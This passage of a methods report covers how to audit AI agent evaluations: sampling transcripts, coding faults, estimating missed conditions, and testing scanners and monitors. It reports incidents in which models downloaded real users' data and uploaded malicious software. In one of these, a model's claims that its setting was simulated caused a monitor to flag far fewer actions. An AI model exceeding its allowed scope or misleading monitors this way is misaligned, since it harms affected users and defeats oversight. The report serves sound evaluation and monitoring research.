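To find silent faults, a reviewer has to choose transcripts without regard to whether anything went wrong. For the network break-in test, the procedure could be:

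1. List every configuration, meaning each combination of task, model, harness version, scorer version and limits. Use the harness's own job records, since a search for relevant transcripts can miss some, as Anthropic's did.
2. Draw runs at random within each configuration, including passes.
3. Remove the score and any message from the scorer.
4. Have two coders independently answer the same four questions about each run.
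5. Measure how often the coders agree, settle their disagreements, and only then reveal the scores.

The failed abort shows how the questions work.

| Question | Answer for the Opus 4.6 run |
|---|---|
| Could the agent complete the task by permitted means? | Not after the target became unreachable |
| Did the tools work? | The abort command did not |
| What score does the work deserve? | Debatable, because the model broke the target itself |
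| Did the agent try to stop, and did the harness let it? | It tried eight times, and the harness never let it |

The third question tests the scorer. Coders write down the score they think the work deserves, then compare it with the recorded one. If they knew beforehand that a run had failed, they might look for the agent's mistakes and never ask whether the scorer was wrong. Hiding the score only partly prevents this, because some transcripts reveal the outcome anyway.

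Passes belong in the sample because unearned credit appears only there.

Coders also need a way to record how much a fault matters. Mohl and colleagues use a scale on which 0 means no evidence of a fault, 1 means possible evidence, 2 means a clear fault that doesn't appear to affect the result, and 3 means a clear fault that changes the pass rate. Coders should also be able to answer "can't tell". The two readers of Bouke's incident reports found feasibility especially hard to judge from a written account, but coders with access to the task files should do better.

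The number of runs to read depends on how common the fault is and how easily a reader recognises it:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − f × s)^n

Here f is the share of a configuration's runs that have the fault, s is the chance that a reader recognises it in a run, and n is the number of runs read. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a fault in 5% of runs requires reading about 75 transcripts if people recognise 80% of faults, or about 120 if software recognises 50%. In both cases, the formula gives a chance of about 5% that every reader misses the fault.

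Finding a fault that affects every run in a configuration, such as a harness that drops long commands, requires reading far fewer transcripts. If every run has the fault (f = 1) and a reader has an 80% chance of noticing it in each transcript (s = 0.8), reading two transcripts leaves a 4% chance of missing it. This assumes the readings are independent. Somebody who doesn't recognise the fault in one transcript probably won't in the next, so adding a second coder may help more than reading a third transcript.

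When a fault is confined to one configuration, reading a few runs from many configurations is better than reading many from one. Suppose there are 40 configurations and the coders have time for 120 runs. If the faulty configuration produced 1% of all runs, a simple random sample of 120 has a 30% chance of missing that configuration entirely. Sampling three runs from each configuration guarantees that the coders read three from the faulty one.

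The results then need weighting. Suppose an old harness version produced 9,000 runs and a new one produced 1,000. Coders read 50 runs from each and find dropped commands in none of the old runs and 40 of the new ones. That is 40% of the runs they read, but the estimate for all 10,000 runs is 8%, because the new version produced only a tenth of them. The estimate still excludes any faults the coders missed.

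### What the records need to contain

Coders can't answer these questions if the harness never stored the evidence. Bouke audited 102 published evaluations of agent safety to see what they recorded.

| Information | Evaluations without it, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Whether an unsuccessful run had used up its budget or failed in some other way | 79 |
| Whether the barrier blocked an attempt to leave the approved scope | 79 |
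| Whether the agent stopped safely | 58 |

In each case, different events end up in one category. An agent that runs out of time just before finishing may succeed with more time, but a higher limit won't help one that submits a wrong answer. If both count as failures, nobody can tell from the score whether the limit was too tight.

For the first two rows, Bouke counted an evaluation that didn't mention the distinction as lacking it, so some teams may have the information in private records. The counts are also approximate, since a second reader who checked 30 of the evaluations agreed on 87% for stopping, but on only 73% to 77% for questions such as blocked attempts and exhausted budgets. Even with every unclear answer treated as favourably as possible, no evaluation recorded everything Bouke's model requires.

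All 102 evaluations measure something close to the topic, such as unauthorised actions, persistence or stopping. Designers of ordinary skill tests, like the break-in test, have less reason to record these distinctions, and their tests may well be worse at capturing them.

Bouke proposes a record with one row for each attempt. Each row shows whether the task was feasible, how large the budget was and whether the agent knew it, what happened, whether an attempt outside the scope had any effect, and where the raw transcript is. It also shows whether the agent tried to stop and whether the harness complied, which would have exposed the broken abort command.

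Bouke designed the record to study how agents escape their limits, so it has no field for whether the scorer judged correctly. To find uninformative measurements, a developer would need to add fields for the submission, the scorer's version and the result of the latest known-answer test.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, start from the needs of people who read published scores. They reviewed 52 papers, interviewed evaluators and policy specialists, and built a tool that asks four questions about a result:

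- Is there enough detail for somebody else to repeat the test?
- How much of the expected documentation exists?
- Who reported the score, and what risks are associated with the benchmark?
- Are scores from different setups or organisations comparable?

They applied the tool to about 102,000 published results. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For tests of agents, the fields for the evaluation's plan and limits were always empty.

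The fourth question can reveal a fault without an incident or a transcript. If two organisations test the same model on the same benchmark and get very different scores, one of their harnesses may be broken. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results that could be compared between organisations, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these gaps will be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling variation.

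Such comparisons are rarely possible. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, and a developer's private test of dangerous skills may have no outside counterpart. Full documentation doesn't guarantee that a test works either, because a team could fill in every field of an evaluation card for a test with a broken scorer.

### The cost of reading and the errors of automated readers

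A single task can use 100 million to a billion tokens, according to Mohl and colleagues, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If two coders each read three runs from each of 40 configurations, and each run takes an hour to read, they would spend 240 hours in total. A developer could do that before a major release, but not after every change to a harness.

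The obvious compromise is to have software check every transcript and people read a random sample. The sample has to include transcripts the software cleared, because people who read only flagged transcripts can find false alarms but not missed faults.

Mohl and colleagues built four such programs, which they call scanners, to look for access to the answers, failed tools, tasks an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. The scanners found real faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people would probably not have found by reading transcripts at random. They also missed faults, and their accuracy varied with the benchmark, the type of fault and the model.

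The scanners' true miss rate may be higher than measured. The human graders in the final test could see the scanners' output while they worked, so they may have overlooked some of the same faults. Other faults, such as a tool that falsely reports a saved change, may not show up in a transcript.

A model's reasoning can mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

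Removing the reasoning would not work for every run. The monitor flagged the research model's run only because the model's reasoning described the harm, and the commands and replies alone would probably not have been enough. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have people check anything flagged in either case, which would take about twice as much computing.

People also make mistakes at that stage. During its work on training environments, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use longer.

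Anthropic trusts its automated graders more for comparing conditions than for measuring absolute rates. The same caution applies to software that searches runs for faults. If it finds broken tools in 3% of runs under one configuration and 30% under another, the difference is more reliable than either rate.

### Who can read the transcripts

Evaluation transcripts contain less private material than customer conversations, but they can still be sensitive. In Anthropic's incidents, models downloaded real users' data. Anthropic decided to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. Transcripts of cybersecurity tests may also describe working attacks, and publishing the solutions could spoil the test for later models.

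Outside reviewers can instead work under an agreement with the developer. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and permits employees to share confidential information. A developer could also publish the coders' answers without the transcripts. Bouke accepts a count of events at each step as the minimum. Outsiders could use such counts to calculate how often a condition occurred, but would have to trust the coders' judgment of each run.

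## Estimating what a taxonomy leaves out

A developer can test a taxonomy directly against conditions found in a random review of evaluation runs, since these were not selected for having caused trouble. Coders try to place each condition in a category, and the developer counts those that don't fit.

Suppose all 300 conditions checked fit a category. If a share p of conditions had no category, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is just under 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of such conditions lack a category. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound at about 3 ÷ n when none of n cases fails, which also gives about 1% for 300 conditions. The bound is about 5% for 60 conditions and about 10% for 30.

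If 12 of the 300 don't fit, the estimate is 4%, with a 95% range of roughly 2% to 7%. The developer also has 12 conditions that may need new categories, and these are probably more useful than the percentage.

The estimate of what a taxonomy leaves out depends on whether the coders count runs or conditions. Suppose that 290 of 300 faulty runs share one fault, a harness that drops long commands, and the other ten each have a different fault. If every fault fits a category, the developer can claim that at most 1% of faulty runs have a fault without a category. But the sample contains only 11 distinct conditions, so the upper bound on the share of conditions without a category is about 24%. Even that figure is rough, because common conditions are more likely to get into the sample.

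The team also has to finish the taxonomy before looking at the sample. If coders add a category whenever something doesn't fit, everything will fit by the end. The team can use half of the conditions to improve the taxonomy and the other half to test it.

### Broad categories and "other"

A taxonomy can also pass a coverage test because its categories are vague. Coders should not count a match to "other" as coverage, but broad headings are harder to judge. In the taxonomy by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, a broken scorer fits the name of the "development and evaluation" group but none of its entries, so coders would count it as covered only if they matched by group.

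*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice matters, using company filings in place of a taxonomy. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers checked, for 1,901 AI incidents, whether the companies involved had disclosed the kind of risk that occurred, either before the incident or in the next filing. They counted an incident as missed if none of those companies had, and repeated the count at three levels of detail.

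| Level at which incident and filing must match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Harms to society missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 risk types | 50.0% | 33% | 98% |
| 7 risk domains | 42.3% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 25.5% | 20% | 33% |

Coarser matching improves the results most where the filings are weakest. With seven domains, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers counts as a warning about damage to the whole information ecosystem, because both fall under misinformation. The share of harms to society counted as missed falls by 40 percentage points, although the filings haven't changed.

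Even with the 24 types, an incident can count as covered when the filing describes its harm only in general terms. Two AI models independently compared the harm in 94 covered incidents with the text of the filing. One found a specific description of the harm in 46 cases, only a general statement in 43, and no real match in 5. In one of the general matches, Microsoft's chatbot produced false statements in long conversations, and the matching text in the filing was "AI algorithms may be flawed." If these 94 are typical of covered incidents and only specific descriptions count, the share of missed incidents would rise from 50% to roughly 70%.

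Allmendinger and colleagues defend matching by type on the grounds that a filing written before an incident can name only the kind of harm. A taxonomy has the same limit, since a category that describes one event exactly is useless for the next. For evaluation faults, a workable standard might be whether an engineer who had read only the category's definition would have looked for the fault. "Scorer rejects correct work" meets that standard, but "testing failure" doesn't. A team can also publish its coverage at two levels of detail, so readers can see how much of it depends on broad headings.

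### The chance that the next item is new

The pattern of categories within a sample also gives a clue to what is missing from it. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a simple estimate from such patterns during their wartime codebreaking:

chance that the next item belongs to an unseen category ≈ categories seen exactly once ÷ items in the sample

Suppose coders sort 300 conditions from scratch, and nine of the resulting categories contain only one condition each. The estimate is 9 ÷ 300, or 3%, because each of those nine conditions would have been new to somebody who had seen only the other 299.

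*STADS* (2018), which applies the method to automated software testing, notes that the inverse of this chance is the number of further tests to expect before something new turns up. At 3%, a new category should turn up after about 33 more conditions, on average. The 3% could belong to one missing category or to fifty very rare ones. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), on the coverage of machine-learning systems, points to the statistician Anne Chao's lower bound on the number of missing categories. Its usual form is the square of the number of categories seen once, divided by twice the number seen exactly twice. With nine categories seen once and six seen twice, the lower bound is about seven.

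Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, recommend using the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to release software. They call it a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets a defect unseen in testing, but their simulation shows that it is conservative only on average. With 20 equally common defects and samples of 50 encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true chance averaged 7.7%. The estimate was too low in 43% of the samples.

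Stricter guarantees exist, but they are wide for small samples. According to a result quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the estimate from N independent items is, with 95% confidence, within this distance of the truth:

1 ÷ N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ N)

The distance is about 30 percentage points for 300 items and about 5 for 10,000. Errors are usually much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of categories. Still, an estimate of 3% from 300 conditions is better for deciding whether to keep looking than for justifying a release.

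The data also have to record repeated encounters with the same hazard. An FMEA table lists each fault only once, so if every row is its own category, the estimate of what is missing is 100%, however thorough the team was.

### Why a low estimate can coexist with large gaps

The method estimates only the chance that the next incident report will need a new category. If each of Wang and colleagues' 12 categories contains at least two incidents, the estimate is zero. Neither this estimate nor their saturation check accounts for conditions that produce no reports.

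The same problem occurs in real data. Kumar and colleagues sorted the cases in InjecAgent, the hidden-instruction test, by the attack surfaces in their registry and found that the cases covered only three of the twelve. If each of those three surfaces has at least two cases, the Good–Turing estimate for missing surfaces is zero, even though nine are missing.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas use the method on the assumption that "a defect reached by many is reported by many". This is reasonable for a crash on a sign-in screen, but it fails for a broken scorer because nobody reports the runs that the fault affects. Reviewers can reduce the problem by searching randomly chosen runs and counting encounters themselves, but only for faults they can recognise.

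### Testing until the risk looks low

Developers rarely fix the sample size in advance. They check the estimate as they test and stop when it seems low enough. Each check is another chance for a lucky streak to make the estimate too low. If a developer checked a 95% bound ten times and the checks were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one bound was wrong. Successive checks share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

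*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound on the rate of new kinds of failure that stays valid however often the developer checks the results. It works like a series of bets. To show that new kinds of failure turn up in fewer than 5% of runs, the developer starts with a stake of 1 and bets that each run will show none. Each run without a new kind of failure increases the stake by 5%, and each new kind of failure reduces it by 95%.

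If the true rate is 5% or more, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake is at most 1 in 20. If the stake reaches that level, the developer can reject a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. An unbroken series of 62 runs is enough, close to the 60 given by the rule of three. The published algorithm combines many bets with different sizes and starting points, so it doesn't follow this schedule exactly.

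On a set of real sessions with coding agents, the new bound was tighter than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks, and even tighter than one designed for a single check. The bound also allows flexible definitions of a new failure. For instance, a developer could count a failure as new if no existing fix would have dealt with it, which is close to asking whether a taxonomy needs another entry.

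The method requires a way to tell whether a run contains a failure. Li, Hays and colleagues show how a cheap, imperfect AI judge can do part of this work, as long as correct labels are available for some runs. But if the procedure relies on a scorer that approves everything, every run counts as clean and the stake grows each time. The bound would then fall below any threshold the developer chose, and sooner than it would with a working scorer.

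### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many animals in a second catch are marked. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, works with two lists of conditions.

Suppose an FMEA team lists 40 conditions in the break-in test, an STPA team lists 30, and 15 appear on both lists. The STPA team found 15 of the FMEA team's 40, or 37.5%. If it found the same share of all conditions, its own 30 are 37.5% of the total, which makes 80. A formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which corrects for small samples, gives a slightly lower figure:

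total ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = 41 × 31 ÷ 16 − 1 ≈ 78

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of conditions on both. The teams found 55 different conditions between them, so about 23 remain unfound. The 95% range for the total is wide, from about 58 to 99.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list makes a condition neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. In practice, some conditions are easier for everybody to find. Suppose there are 100 conditions, 50 easy and 50 hard, and that each team independently finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each list has 50 entries, and 34 appear on both. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 73. The teams have found 66, so they conclude about seven are left, when there are 34.

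The formula will instead overestimate the total if one team looks mainly at software and the other mainly at staffing, because their lists will overlap very little.

The estimate also leaves out conditions that neither team could ever find. If the break-in test had 20 of these in addition to the 100, both lists would be unchanged, and so would the estimate of 73. Even if the two teams worked completely independently, their estimate would not include these 20.

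Public incident databases are poor candidates for this method. Those that draw on news tend to include the same cases, the ones that attract journalists, and to miss the rest. The databases also define incidents differently, which makes it harder to decide whether two entries describe the same one.

### Two workshops in a London clinic

Teams seldom produce two lists to compare. Of 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 used only one method. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) set up such a comparison in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studying a London service in which pharmacists look after patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

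Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, met on the same day. One spent two hours on a structured what-if analysis, a form of guided brainstorming, and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a health care version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and listed 72. Two researchers then compared the lists.

| | What-if list | FMEA list |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
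| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

The match counts differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other listed as one. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most serious and in need of further analysis, none had a full match on the what-if list, and seven had no match at all.

Potts and colleagues used Chapman's formula, counting each partial match as half, to estimate that about 190 risks might exist. The two groups had found roughly 110. The estimate would be about 150 if partial matches counted as full matches, and nearly 260 if they didn't count at all. The researchers agreed only moderately when they first judged the matches independently, before they introduced the partial category.

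Even 190 may well be too low. Both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, with the same facilitators, which would make their lists more alike. The diagram covered only steps the service controlled. Investigations of past incidents had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a major problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples. The FMEA group raised patients' understanding of their treatment but set it aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise.

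The clinic's incidents therefore revealed a gap in the hazard analyses, whereas the usual problem is that incident reports miss silent conditions. An evaluation team that compares an FMEA with an STPA should have the two analysis teams draw their own diagrams, and then check both analyses against past incidents.

### Hazard analyses against incident reports

Researchers have also tested hospital hazard analyses against earlier or later incident reports. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, asked two teams at English teaching hospitals to carry out separate FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then searched three years of the hospitals' incident reports and found 22 within the scope of the analysis.

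The two teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 of the 22 incidents, or 59%. Of the nine they had missed, two involved a prescription for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein, and seven involved an omitted dose, which was the most commonly reported failure. With only 22 incidents, the 95% range for the share covered is roughly 39% to 77%.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a later study at a British radiotherapy centre, reported a similar result. The local FMEA had missed 13 of 38 incidents, so it covered 66% of them.

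Both percentages measure the share of reported incidents that a hazard analysis covered. A taxonomy built from the same incidents would have scored 100%, so these figures can't be used to rank the two approaches. They do show that a team can examine a process step by step and still miss something as ordinary as a forgotten dose. Neither study measured how many conditions in a hazard analysis have a category in an incident-derived taxonomy. That comparison would be more informative about silent conditions.

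In the antibiotic study, the FMEA teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the people who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have been too pessimistic, or the reports may have left out most of what happened. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which hospital reporting systems caught only about 6% of the harmful events that a review of patient records found, and another study in which staff reported 1% of prescribing errors.

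### Correcting for what a search misses

A detector's recall is the share of real cases that it finds. If somebody knows the recall, they can correct a count:

estimated number of cases = confirmed finds ÷ recall

Suppose a scanner flags 14 runs, and people confirm that 10 of them have a fault. If the scanner's recall is 80%, there are probably about 12.5 faulty runs in total (10 / 0.8). Dividing all 14 flagged runs by the recall would inflate the four false alarms as well.

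A developer could estimate the scanner's recall by planting known faults, as in a known-answer test. If the scanner finds 16 of 20 planted faults, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. Ten confirmed finds could then correspond to about 11 to 17 faulty runs.

The correction is unstable when recall is low, because a small difference in recall greatly changes the result. At 6% recall, the 22 antibiotic reports would represent about 370 incidents, and at 1% they would represent 2,200. Neither figure is a real estimate, since nobody measured the recall for those two drugs.

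If reviewers find no faults, dividing that count by their recall still gives zero, which would be misleading. The developer can instead adjust the rule of three for recall. If reviewers with 80% recall find no fault in 300 randomly chosen runs, the upper bound is 3 ÷ (300 × 0.8), or 1.25% of runs.

An average recall can also hide large differences between kinds of fault. A scanner might find every crash but none of the cases where a tool falsely reports that it saved a change. Its recall for those false reports is zero, and no correction is possible, because it would find none however many there were.

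### News reports against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare an incident database with a more complete record. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database. The database had 0 to 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

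The researchers used both records to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The two agreed in 15.3% of 85 months. Some agreement would arise by luck, and the researchers calculated how much from how often each record produced each phase. The answer was 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement goes beyond luck, as a share of the most it could:

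kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.062 indicates almost no agreement beyond chance. The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated (0.123). Delays in news coverage don't explain the low agreement, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never produced a statistically significant correlation.

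Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 of 85 months in which the database had no incident. Those months fell into the phase "no evidenced occurrence", which the state's record never produced. The two sources could therefore agree in at most 39 months, and they did so in 13. The database also covers incidents outside California, which would lower the agreement further. The paper's exact figures are somewhat uncertain because it dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months rather than 85.

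This comparison tests whether news reports reflect how often a known hazard occurs. It doesn't reveal a missing category, since both records have one for collisions.

The state also collects miles driven, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026), a business-school professor who advised the project argues that most other uses of AI have no such denominator. For example, nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences, so researchers can't turn a count of unfair ones into a rate. Evaluations can have a denominator, because a harness can count its own runs. A developer that keeps those records can calculate how often a fault occurs without relying on reports.

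### An order for the checks

An evaluation team should first measure what share of planted faults its reviewers find, because every later figure depends on that share. If the reviewers miss most of the faults, the team needs to improve its review before reading more runs. The table continues the break-in example with invented results.

| Check, in order | Result | What the team can claim |
|---|---|---|
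| Plant known faults in copies of stored runs | Reviewers find 16 of 20 | The review finds about 80% of faults like these |
| Read randomly chosen runs | 10 confirmed faults in 300 runs | About 4% of runs have a fault of a kind the review can find |
| Sort distinct conditions from runs and task audits into the finished taxonomy | All 60 fit a specific category | At most about 5% of the conditions these searches find lack a category |
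| Count the categories with only one example | 3 among the 60 conditions | The next condition has about a 5% chance of belonging to a category not yet seen in the sample |
| Have two teams analyse the test separately | Lists of 40 and 30, with 15 shared | There are about 78 conditions, and more if both teams favoured the same ones |

If several of the 60 conditions don't fit, the team revises the taxonomy and tests it on conditions it hasn't used before. If many categories have only one example, the team keeps searching. The team compares two lists last because this takes the most work and can show that conditions are missing even after every condition found so far has a category.

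Alongside these figures, the team should publish the planted faults that nobody found, of which there are four in the example. If one is a scorer that accepts an empty file, the team can't claim that its evaluations are free of that fault, however many runs it has read. It could add an automatic check for the fault and, until the check works, keep the fault on the list of hazards the developer hasn't ruled out.
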